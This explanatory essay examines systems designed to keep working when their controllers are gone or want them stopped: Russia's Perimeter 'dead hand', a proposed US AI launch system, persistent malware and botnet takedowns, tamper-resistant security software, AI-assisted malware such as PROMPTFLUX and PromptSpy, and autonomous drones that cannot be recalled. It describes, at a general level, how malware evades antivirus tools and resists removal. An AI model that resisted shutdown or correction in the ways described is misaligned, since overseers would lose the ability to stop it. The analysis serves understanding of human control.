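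The evidence that Perimeter restrained anyone is thin. It comes mainly from a few insiders, and there is no public record of a Soviet leader switching the system on and deciding to wait. In 2018 General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter was working and that Russia had improved it, but that few missiles would be left by the time it operated. Even with Perimeter in place, he argued, Russia would have to adopt a policy of striking first if the United States put new missiles in Europe.

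Perimeter is no longer secret. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, invoked the system by its nickname, the Dead Hand, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

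### American and British arrangements

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, as part of its Emergency Rocket Communications System, and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions. Thompson reports that it never combined the two into an automatic system, for fear of accidents. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* emphasises that somebody still had to decide to use the rockets.

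America relied more on people. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times. If an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground, the aircraft's crew could order the missiles to launch. The Americans told the Soviets about it, as Schelling's reasoning implies they should.

Presidents had also delegated some of their authority. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checked for almost the same conditions. The Americans gave the decision to generals, who might have known more about the situation than junior officers in a bunker. But giving more people the authority to launch increases the risk that one of them will do so by mistake or without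 good reason.

Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters of instruction to the captains of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Each captain keeps the letter in a safe and may open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. The navy destroys the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

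| Country | What is meant to survive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A bunker with sensors, and command rockets | Duty officers in the bunker, by most accounts |
| United States (Cold War) | Command aircraft, and officers with delegated authority | A senior officer |
| Britain | A submarine at sea | The prime minister in advance, or the captain |

The prime minister's letter is an unusual commitment because nobody else knows what it says. A secret commitment was useless in the example of East and West, but Britain publicises the existence of the letters and the submarines and hides only the instructions. An attacker therefore cannot rule out retaliation, and even a small chance of it may be enough to deter an attack. The secrecy also lets the prime minister decide against killing millions of people for no purpose.

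### "Always" and "never"

Those who control nuclear weapons want them always to work when a legitimate leader gives the order, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma, because measures that serve one goal often undermine the other. For example, requiring a code that only the president holds prevents a rogue officer from using a weapon, but it also prevents a loyal officer from using it after the president has died.

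The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, in the early 1960s. Officials worried that American weapons stationed with allies in Europe had too little protection, and President Kennedy ordered locks for them in 1962. An officer has to enter the right code before the weapon can be armed. Some later locks also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief can't keep guessing the code.

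The people who had to use the locks did not always want them. Thompson reports that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, set all its codes to strings of zeros, and that the Defense Department did not find out until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code on its Minuteman missiles. If the story is true, commanders who cared mainly that the weapons would work when ordered had quietly removed a protection against unauthorized use.

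A lock with a secret code restrains only people who do not have the code. Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian high commands held all the codes needed for an all-out attack and did not have to get them from their presidents. They could therefore still retaliate if their presidents were killed, but the locks could not stop them from launching without presidential approval. British missile submarines have no lock that needs a code from shore. Such a lock would defeat the purpose of the prime minister's letter, because there might be nobody left ashore to send the code.

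According to Podvig's book, the Soviet command system would not transmit a launch order until the early-warning system had reported a missile attack. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate a false report by hand, so the leader could not easily start a war alone. But an accidental false alarm would have removed this protection.

### Testing the idea against false alarms

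Warnings of a possible attack used to be routine. Around 1979, American warning centres held conference calls about 1,500 to 2,000 events a year, or four or five a day, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Officers quickly dismissed nearly all of them. A few false alarms were more serious. In 1979 someone ran a training tape on the live American system, which then showed a large Soviet attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as missile launches.

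A false warning is harder to catch than unauthorised access or a failed component. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains that designers can make a system recognise the last two because the sequence of events differs from a normal launch. After a false warning, however, everyone follows the same steps as in a real attack.

Barrett analyses these dangers with fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of events could lead to a disaster. One tree covers launches in response to an early-warning alarm. In normal times, officers can usually find a harmless cause for a minor alarm. In a crisis, the same alarm may be as dangerous as a serious one if they cannot explain it before their leaders have to decide whether to launch. Shorter warning times therefore make mistakes more likely, even if the sensors are just as reliable.

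On 25 January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radar it looked like a missile fired from a submarine. The alert reached the nuclear briefcases of President Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the general staff, who held an emergency conference. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. A single rocket could not have destroyed Russia's missiles, but Barrett suggests that officials feared a nuclear explosion high above the country, which could have disabled Russian electronics before a larger attack.

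The best argument for Perimeter is that it would not have responded to the Norwegian rocket, because its sensors detect explosions on Russian territory and there were none. Barrett notes that some Western analysts, including Blair in his later work, thought relying on Perimeter could be safer than launching on warning.

Perimeter can still produce false alarms of its own. In Barrett's fault tree, a mistaken launch requires several things to go wrong together:

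chance of a mistaken launch = chance of a crisis in which Perimeter is on × chance of an apparent nuclear explosion × chance that communications fail at the same time × chance that the operator fires.

Barrett does not put numbers on these four chances. Suppose they are 1 in 20 per year, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, which multiply to a risk of 1 in 4 million per year. If the explosion is a terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow, though, it will probably also cut the lines to the command post. That brings the third chance close to 1 and raises the risk to about 1 in 40,000 per year. Spare channels in an aircraft are less useful for the same reason, because a single cause can make several of them fail together.

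An exploding asteroid is a less likely trigger. Barrett cites an estimate that about one a year explodes with a force of at least 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. If these explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 16,000 years. To be a trigger, it would also have to coincide with a crisis and a loss of communications.

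Barrett worries more about an attack by a third country. If China, for example, attacked Moscow and its communications together, this would produce exactly the signs that Perimeter looks for, and the operator might blame the United States. Better detection of explosions would not solve this, because a sensor cannot identify who sent the bomb.

### The proposal for an American AI "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States build its own system. *America Needs a Dead Hand*, available from Air University, argues that new weapons are leaving leaders too little time to respond. It quotes a RAND engineer who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. As one solution, Lowther and McGiffin suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among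 responses that leaders had approved in advance, and direct the nuclear forces.

The proposal resembles Perimeter but has a different aim. Perimeter gave leaders a reason to wait until bombs had exploded, whereas Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system fast enough to respond before incoming missiles landed. Such a system would have to act on warnings, so it would be exposed to false alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

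Critics responded quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recalled that Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, had called the Soviet high command "crazy" for building Perimeter, mainly because removing people could lead to an accidental war. The following month Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was one area where he would not want AI making decisions. Clingendael Spectator's *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* later argued that AI cannot understand context and intent or question an order as a person can, and that people may trust its advice too readily.

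Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The warning system showed one missile, then two more, then another two, according to Imbrie and Buchanan's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*. Petrov reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

An AI system today might well reason as Petrov did, but its developers would find it much harder to show beforehand that it always would. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so they would have to train and test the system on simulations. The real false alarms came from causes that the designers had not foreseen, so even a thousand correct answers in simulations would be little evidence that the system would recognize the next false alarm caused by something like a faulty chip.

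The United States also has less need for such speed than the Soviet Union had. Podvig calculated in 2006 that most of the American warheads likely to survive a first strike were on submarines, which do not have to fire within minutes. An attack could still kill the president and destroy the links that carry launch orders, but hardened communications and a clear line of succession could address that danger while leaving people time to think.

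A later article in War on the Rocks, the American defence website that first published Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, warns that Russia might automate the launch decision, and cites Perimeter as a precedent.

### Pledges to keep people in control

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In December 2024 Congress passed an annual defence act that makes it US policy not to let AI weaken the principle that carrying out a nuclear launch requires human action.

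China accepted part of this in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a short political statement with no way to verify compliance, and Biden left office two months later.

At the start of 2026, Russia had apparently made no comparable pledge about AI. Under its nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This does not rule out a system that acts on the president's decision after the president is dead, because the Soviet leader also had to authorise Perimeter in advance.

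The American wording of 2022 is broader than the Lima statement because it covers the information a president receives as well as the decision. This matters because warning systems can be highly automated. Ryabikhin describes how the designers of Russia's satellite warning system originally planned to let operators assess the images themselves, then removed that option, arguing that experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and might be upset. The system now raises the threat level automatically, though an operator can argue that a warning is mistaken. A president who ordered a launch because of such a warning would technically satisfy a pledge of human control over the decision, even if nobody had had time to check the warning.

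## Malware that survives removal, and security software that does the same

People who write malicious software (malware) build it to keep working after the computer's rightful owner tries to delete it, much as Soviet engineers built Perimeter to keep working after an enemy had killed its commanders. The owner is the authorised operator, so malware that survives removal is a case of wrongful continuation, and its makers intend it. Security companies use similar methods to stop intruders from disabling their own programs, and in 2024 one of those programs crashed millions of computers it was meant to protect.

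### Why attackers pay to stay

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, sorted by purpose. MITRE's *Persistence* describes the purpose of one category: "The adversary is trying to maintain their foothold." The category covers ways of keeping access to a computer through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. In its own *Persistence*, the Russian security company Kaspersky says attackers use the extra time to spy, steal data and money, or sell the access to other criminals.

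Attackers pay to make malware persist because breaking in again usually costs more than staying. Suppose a break-in costs $2,000 in stolen passwords, deceptive emails and labour, and the victim restarts the computer once a month. An attacker whose program vanished at every restart would spend $24,000 a year on break-ins. If making the program survive restarts costs an extra $3,000, the attacker would spend $5,000 in the first year instead. The real difference may be larger, because the owner may have fixed the original weakness in the meantime, and the attacker could not use it again.

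To survive a restart, malware has to leave something behind on the computer, which an investigator may find. Attackers may not bother if they can easily break in again. Mirai, a program that took over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected cameras and routers in 2016, disappeared from a device whenever the owner restarted it. But many of the devices still had their factory passwords, so another infected device could take them over again within minutes.

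### Cutting off the criminals

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls, usually without the owners' knowledge. Cleaning a single computer hardly affects the botnet, so investigators try to cut all the computers off from the criminal.

In late 2008 the security firm FireEye tried to cut criminals off from Srizbi, a botnet they used to send spam. The infected computers checked web domains for instructions, and FireEye registered those domains before the criminals could. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, this worked for about two weeks. FireEye then ran short of money to keep registering domains, and the criminals regained control.

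Defenders made a much larger attempt against Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that appeared in November 2008. About four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used, but many owners had not installed it. Most estimates put the number of infected computers above five million, and one was as high as 15 million. Every day, all the infected computers generated the same list of 250 domains and checked them for new instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only one. Security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed a working group to block all 250, relying mainly on voluntary cooperation. They could not take control of the infected computers by registering a domain themselves, because the author had used encryption to prevent anyone else from sending instructions the worm would accept.

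In early 2009 the author released a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, spread over more than 100 national and other registries. Each infected computer tried only 500 of them. If the author registered one domain a day, a particular computer would have a 1% chance of finding it that day. Over 30 days, its chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%.

The author would have to register 30 domains in that time, while the defenders would have to block 1.5 million to rule it out. The working group still blocked most of them. However, the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, and some members thought the domains were a distraction from this.

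The new version was also harder to remove. It checked for security tools every second and shut them down, blocked the websites of security companies, and disabled Windows' safe mode, which people use for repairs. It also deleted the saved settings an owner could have used to restore the computer to an earlier state.

The working group considered its biggest success to be keeping the author from controlling the botnet, and its biggest failure to be not cleaning the infected computers. Conficker's only known uses were sending spam and selling fake antivirus software. The group may have prevented others, but the publicity may also have scared the author off. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a study from Delft University of Technology, found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years after defenders had cut the botnet off, although its creators had abandoned it.

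### Courts, police and comebacks

GameOver Zeus, which appeared in 2011 and stole banking passwords, had no central server to seize because infected computers relayed orders to one another. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware* puts its size at 500,000 to a million computers and the losses at more than $100 million. In 2014 a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the government to redirect the computers to substitute servers when they requested orders. Police in more than ten countries took part, and American prosecutors charged a Russian man with helping to run the network.

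About a month later, all or nearly all of the active computers were in contact only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. But the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, because investigators could cut off the criminals all at once but somebody had to clean each computer individually.

Researchers discovered Emotet in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, and its operators later rented out access to infected computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes Emotet's several hundred servers around the world, which were arranged partly to withstand a takedown. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of the servers from the inside. The authorities had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared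 to have been infected in roughly the previous nine months.

Emotet regularly fetched updates from its servers, so police replaced the malware there with a file of their own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that this file cut the infected computers off from the criminals but did not remove any other malware that Emotet had already installed. On 25 April, the police had Emotet remove itself from all the computers they could reach. The criminals had built a reliable way to change software on other people's computers, and the police also used it without the owners' permission. Few owners would object to losing Emotet, but a mistake in the police file could have damaged computers in many countries. The Justice Department stressed that the operation did not extend to the owners' information.

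Emotet returned in November 2021. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reported that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. A coalition of companies removed 94% of its most important servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims over the next 11 months. In effect, each gang was a backup for the other, so police could erase every copy of Emotet and its authors, their code and their business partners would still remain.

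Later operations have had similar trouble. Shadowserver, a non-profit that helps to notify victims, reports in *News & Insights* (2026) that the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers under a court order in August 2023. In May 2025 Qakbot and TrickBot were both among the targets of Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign, as Riehle (2025) reports in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*. The same campaign took down servers for StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026, and Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) announced that authorities had "neutralised" StealC and two other programs. Less than five months later, authorities had to act against StealC again, as Otto (2026) describes in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

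Sality, which began in 2003, was the longest-lived of these networks. Like GameOver Zeus, it had no central server. Each infected computer kept a list of others that could pass on messages, which made the network hard to disrupt. On 31 August 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike, working with police, put false entries in those lists so that the computers lost contact with one another and with the operator. According to CyberScoop, CrowdStrike said the properties that had made Sality resilient also "created the conditions for its undoing". The infected machines trusted one another, and anyone who learned to imitate one could exploit that.

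By then Sality was small. The operation cut off just over 15,000 computers, though CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* gives a lifetime total of more than 11 million internet addresses (one computer may use many). CrowdStrike estimated that the operator had stolen at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency by one method. That is very little for a botnet but enough to support one person with low costs, and a modest income may have attracted less police attention. The operator is still at large. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, the operator may try to rebuild.

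### Malware with a built-in end

Attackers sometimes limit how long their own programs run. The last version of Conficker, which installed fake antivirus software, was set to delete itself on 3 May 2009 and leave the previous version running. Some researchers concluded that the author had rented out the botnet until that date.

Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, had built-in limits. Researchers discovered it in June 2010. The security company Symantec found that the worm would stop spreading on 24 June 2012, and that a copy on a USB stick would infect no more than three computers. Its destructive part activated only on industrial equipment set up in a particular way. Richard Clarke, a former White House official, thought the worm looked as though Washington lawyers had supervised it. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created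 Stuxnet, but neither country has ever officially admitted it.

Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz despite its limits. By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran, but the worm's narrow targeting meant that nearly all of them suffered little harm. An end date, like an expiring licence on an AI chip, takes effect even if nobody can reach the machine. But the designers have to choose the right date in advance. Stuxnet expired two years after it was discovered, so the date didn't help anyone who wanted it stopped sooner.

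WannaCry was a worm that an outsider could stop. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and on 12 May 2017 it spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals among many other victims. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact a web domain with a long, meaningless name, and it stopped if the domain answered. Nobody had registered the domain, so it didn't answer.

Two British researchers, Marcus Hutchins and Jamie Hankins, registered the domain that same day, according to Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock*. Researchers routinely register the domains that malware contacts to count the infected computers. Hutchins, who wrote under the name MalwareTech, called his account *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) because he had not known what registering the domain would do. His employer, Kryptos Logic, credited the domain with averting 16 million ransoms in two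 weeks in *WannaCry* (2017). That figure is probably only a rough indication of scale, since the same computer can contact a domain many times.

There are two main explanations for the domain check. One is that the authors wanted a kill switch in case the worm got out of hand. But anybody could use it for the price of a domain, whereas Conficker's author had used encryption to reserve control of that worm more than eight years earlier. The other is that the check was meant to frustrate researchers, who often run malware in an isolated test system that answers every request, even one to a domain that does not exist. A worm that gets an answer from a nonexistent domain is therefore probably being tested, and it would reveal less about itself by stopping. If that was the plan, using one fixed name was a serious mistake, because once somebody registered it, every copy of the worm would react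 as if it were being tested.

Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that somebody was always bound to register the domain. The article casts doubt on both the theory that the domain check was a deliberate kill switch and the theory that it was meant to detect analysis laboratories. Some researchers suspect that the worm escaped or that its creators released it unfinished, which would explain a crude check of either kind. Sophos concluded that nobody can be certain unless the creators explain themselves. The laboratory theory at least requires only a careless programmer, whereas the kill-switch theory requires one who wanted control over the worm but let anyone who registered the domain stop it.

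The switch protected only computers that could reach the domain, so a company that blocked the address as suspicious removed its own protection. Criminals with botnets derived from Mirai tried to knock the domain offline, which would have let the worm resume. Within three days, Check Point had found and registered a second domain, used by a new version of the worm. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported about one connection a second. Other versions had no domain check. A researcher quoted by SecurityWeek attributed them to the same gang because they used the same Bitcoin wallets, though someone else could have edited a copy of the worm and left the wallet addresses unchanged.

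### Why security software resists being turned off

Intruders often try to disable security software before they do anything else, as Conficker did. Password protection alone is not enough, because an intruder may have stolen the administrator's password.

Since 2013 Windows has therefore let approved antivirus programs run in a protected form that even an administrator cannot stop in the usual way. In 2019 Microsoft added "tamper protection" to its own antivirus program to block other software from changing important settings. Companies can normally still turn off their security software from a central control system or with a code that the security team holds. An intruder on one computer probably can't reach either of these, but the central system becomes an attractive target, as a licensing service for AI chips would be.

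Many security products also run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the computer. From there they can start before most malware, see what other programs are doing and resist interference. But an error in the kernel usually stops the whole computer, while a crash in an ordinary program does not.

### The update that stopped 8.5 million computers

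On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to Falcon, its main security product. The update was a small file describing suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike later found that the file made Falcon read a 21st item from a list of only 20. Falcon did this in the kernel, so Windows shut down to avoid further damage.

Restarting did not help most of the computers. Falcon loaded early in each startup so that it would be running before any malware, and it often crashed the machine again before a correction could download. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, banks and hospitals relied on. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

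Technicians had to start many of the computers in safe mode and delete the file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key, which some companies had stored on computers that had also crashed. If half of the 8.5 million machines needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken more than a million hours.

An intruder could not easily have stopped Falcon on all those computers, but its supplier did so by accident. The damage came from the privileged position that made Falcon hard to disable, combined with an update that reached everyone at once, and not directly from the protections against tampering. Some customers had chosen to run older versions of the program in case a new one was faulty, but that choice did not apply to this kind of file. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a hundred of the affected machines, about 85,000 would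 have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. The drawback is that the other 99% would wait longer for protection against a new attack. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and lets customers decide how soon they receive them.

Since April 2025, Microsoft has required security companies in its antivirus programme to release updates gradually and monitor them for problems. In August 2025 it introduced "quick machine recovery", which lets a Windows 11 computer that cannot start connect to Microsoft from a separate recovery system and download a repair. Microsoft turned this on by default for home users and, in early 2026, for professional editions that no organisation manages. It left larger organisations to choose. The feature could have spared many technicians from having to visit computers in person in 2024, but it also gives Microsoft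 another way to change a computer while its owner is locked out.

The more fundamental change is to move security products out of the kernel, so that a crash in one would not bring down the whole computer. In July 2025 Microsoft began giving some security companies, including CrowdStrike, early access to a version of Windows designed for this. Microsoft did not announce a date by which all security products must move out of the kernel. The companies have reason to be cautious, because a program outside the kernel is generally easier for an intruder to stop, and they would have to depend on Windows to protect it. Some would also worry that Microsoft might keep better access for its own competing products. After the 2024 failure, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close off the kernel as Apple had done, because of a 2009 understanding with the European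 Commission.

### LoJax: anti-theft software in the hands of spies

LoJack, made by Absolute Software, helps people find stolen laptops. Once an owner activates it, the laptop contacts the company over the internet, and the owner can learn where it is. A thief is likely to wipe or replace the disk. LoJack has to survive both, so part of it is stored in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer before Windows loads. Many manufacturers shipped laptops with this part already installed but inactive.

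In 2018 researchers found copies of an old version of LoJack's small Windows program that had been altered to report to spies instead of to Absolute Software. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes the copies to Sednit, also known as Fancy Bear, the hacking group that the US Justice Department has blamed for breaking into the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and Central and Eastern Europe.

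The spies had changed only a few dozen bytes of LoJack. Many antivirus companies had put LoJack on their lists of trusted programs, so the altered version was less likely to raise an alarm. On some computers, ESET found LoJax but no other Sednit tools. In its longer white paper, ESET suggests that the group kept LoJax there so it could get back in if it lost access to the rest of the network.

Sednit also wrote its own firmware component, which reinstalled the altered program whenever the computer started. ESET thinks the group may have been imitating LoJack's method. ESET confirmed only one successful installation, but it was the first time anyone had found such a component in a real victim's firmware. Replacing the disk would not remove it. The owner had to manually rewrite the firmware with a copy made for that model of motherboard, or replace the motherboard.

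A feature that survives a thief's attempt to wipe a laptop also survives an owner's attempt to clean it, because the firmware cannot detect who is replacing the disk. Even when no spies are involved, someone who buys a second-hand laptop with LoJack still active will have as much trouble removing it as a thief would, until the seller has it deactivated.

The LoJack case does not show that nobody should make such software, because the problem was a specific flaw in the old version, which did not check whether the server giving it instructions belonged to Absolute Software. Researchers had described the danger by 2014, four years before the altered copies came to light, and the company said in 2018 that recent versions were not affected. Conficker, by contrast, was designed to take orders only from the right person. This check matters more in a program that its owner cannot easily remove, because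 the owner may have no other defence if somebody else takes control of it. ESET also recommended Secure Boot, a setting that makes a computer reject startup software without a valid digital signature, which Sednit's component lacked.

### Malware that consults an AI model

In 2025 security companies began to find malware that queries an AI model while running. That November, Google's threat researchers reported on PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google had seen no sign that PROMPTFLUX could yet break into a victim's network. Changing code to avoid detection is an old method that Emotet used years earlier without AI.

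The same report described a program that the group behind LoJax had used against Ukraine. The program queried a language model for commands to collect information and documents from the infected computer. This was a real operation, but the group used the model to help with spying, not to keep the malware installed.

PromptSpy, an Android program that ESET described in February 2026, used AI to make itself harder to close. Keeping an app in the list of recent apps makes it harder to close, but the steps differ between Android phones. PromptSpy sent Gemini a description of what was on the screen and followed the instructions it got back, so its programmer did not have to prepare for each type of phone separately. ESET had not seen it on customers' devices and thought it might be only a demonstration. The program's main defence against removal was much simpler. It placed invisible areas over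 the buttons that the owner would press to uninstall it, though the owner could get around them by restarting the phone in safe mode.

These reports suggest that, up to early 2026, AI had made some malware more adaptable but had done little to make it harder to remove. Malware that relies on a company's model can be easier to stop, because the company can close the account it uses, as Google did with accounts linked to PROMPTFLUX. Closing accounts would not stop malware that runs its own model on the victim's computer. In 2025, researchers at New York University showed with experimental ransomware that such malware is possible.

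## Weapons that carry on when their radio link is cut

Armies disrupt drones with jammers, transmitters that drown out the operator's radio signal, much as police disrupt a botnet by cutting it off from the criminals who send it orders. If a drone abandons its mission whenever it loses contact, the enemy can end that mission from a distance without a password. Designers can prevent this by letting the drone continue alone, but then its own operators can't call it off either.

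### How a jammer beats a pilot

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, the drone receives them in this proportion:

jammer's signal ÷ pilot's signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)².

Suppose a pilot is flying a drone towards a truck 10.5 kilometres away, and the truck carries a jammer. After the drone has flown one kilometre, the pilot's signal is about 90 times stronger than the jammer's. When the drone is 500 metres from the truck, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger than the pilot's. Relays, directional antennas and radios that keep changing frequency all help the pilot, but hills and buildings tend to block the signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control near the end of the flight, when accurate steering matters most.

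Some pilots in Ukraine control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds as the drone flies and is immune to radio jamming. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that pilots have become prime targets, and the cable does nothing to protect them. A drone that needs no pilot solves both the jamming problem and the danger to pilots.

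Letting a drone finish an attack alone may also save money. Suppose a $500 drone hits its target one time in five because of jamming, so each hit costs $2,500. If adding a $300 computer lets it finish the attack alone and raises its success rate to 60%, each hit costs about $1,330. The computer is worth buying if it raises the success rate above 32%. These figures are invented, but such computers do cost only a few hundred dollars. The calculation also leaves out the harm to anyone the drone hits by mistake, which may not fall on the army that buys it.

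### What a drone can do without its pilot

Designers have to choose the drone's lost-link behaviour before it takes off.

| After losing contact, the drone will | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Return to base | Jamming saves the target, and the enemy may follow the drone to its operators |
| Land | The enemy may capture it intact |
| Loiter until contact returns | It may run out of power or be an easy target |
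| Self-destruct | Its owner loses a drone each time the enemy jams one, and debris may hurt people below |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | The target may have moved or civilians may have arrived, and nobody can cancel the attack |
| Choose a target itself | It may attack the wrong thing, and nobody can correct it |

A drone can also combine these responses, for instance by loitering for five minutes and then flying home. Civilian drones are often set to return, but this only works if the drone can determine its position, and armies often jam satellite navigation too.

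A drone's radio link can fail even without enemy interference. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed route home, and it flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before the operators regained control. The year before, the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and used one of its own fighters to shoot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace.

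Weapons that continue to a chosen target are not new. An artillery shell, for example, can't be recalled after it is fired. Some older weapons also select their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar transmitter and then dives at it. Few civilian objects produce the kind of signal it detects. It is much harder for a drone with a camera to pick out military trucks, because civilians drive trucks too.

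### On-board guidance in Ukraine

By early 2026, drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine were sometimes completing the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), relaying an article from the same newspaper, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming and can attack without human intervention in the final stage.

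In most of these attacks, a person had already picked the target. For example, the pilot locks the drone onto a vehicle, and the on-board computer keeps the vehicle in view and steers towards it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale before the recent experiments.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If the enemy has jammed the link, the pilot can't call off the attack during that time, even if a child runs into view. The drone is like a power press that must complete its stroke once the operator has tripped it. The pilot's judgement about the target is still fairly reliable after 18 seconds, but a drone that searches for a target by itself for half an hour relies on much older information.

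### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that his drones had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications and used on-board AI to search for and attack targets.

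Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as telling the magazine, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones sent back no video, so his company later flew piloted drones to the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the trial.

The evidence is weak. The claim comes from the maker of the drones, who may benefit from the publicity, and the Ukrainian military did not answer the magazine's questions. Nobody has published a recording of the attack. The area was a battlefield full of artillery and other drones, so finding two bodies there does not prove what killed them. Even so, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the deaths as established and probably the first of their kind.

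In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data connection, but it did not establish that any drone had killed a target it had chosen itself.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drones' radio link was dropped before the attack, not cut by jamming during it. The drones therefore needed no lost-link behaviour, but operators could not recall them. Little evidence of what they attacked remained either, because the link that lets operators stop a drone also lets them see what it is attacking. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly like this behind enemy lines, no one can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike.

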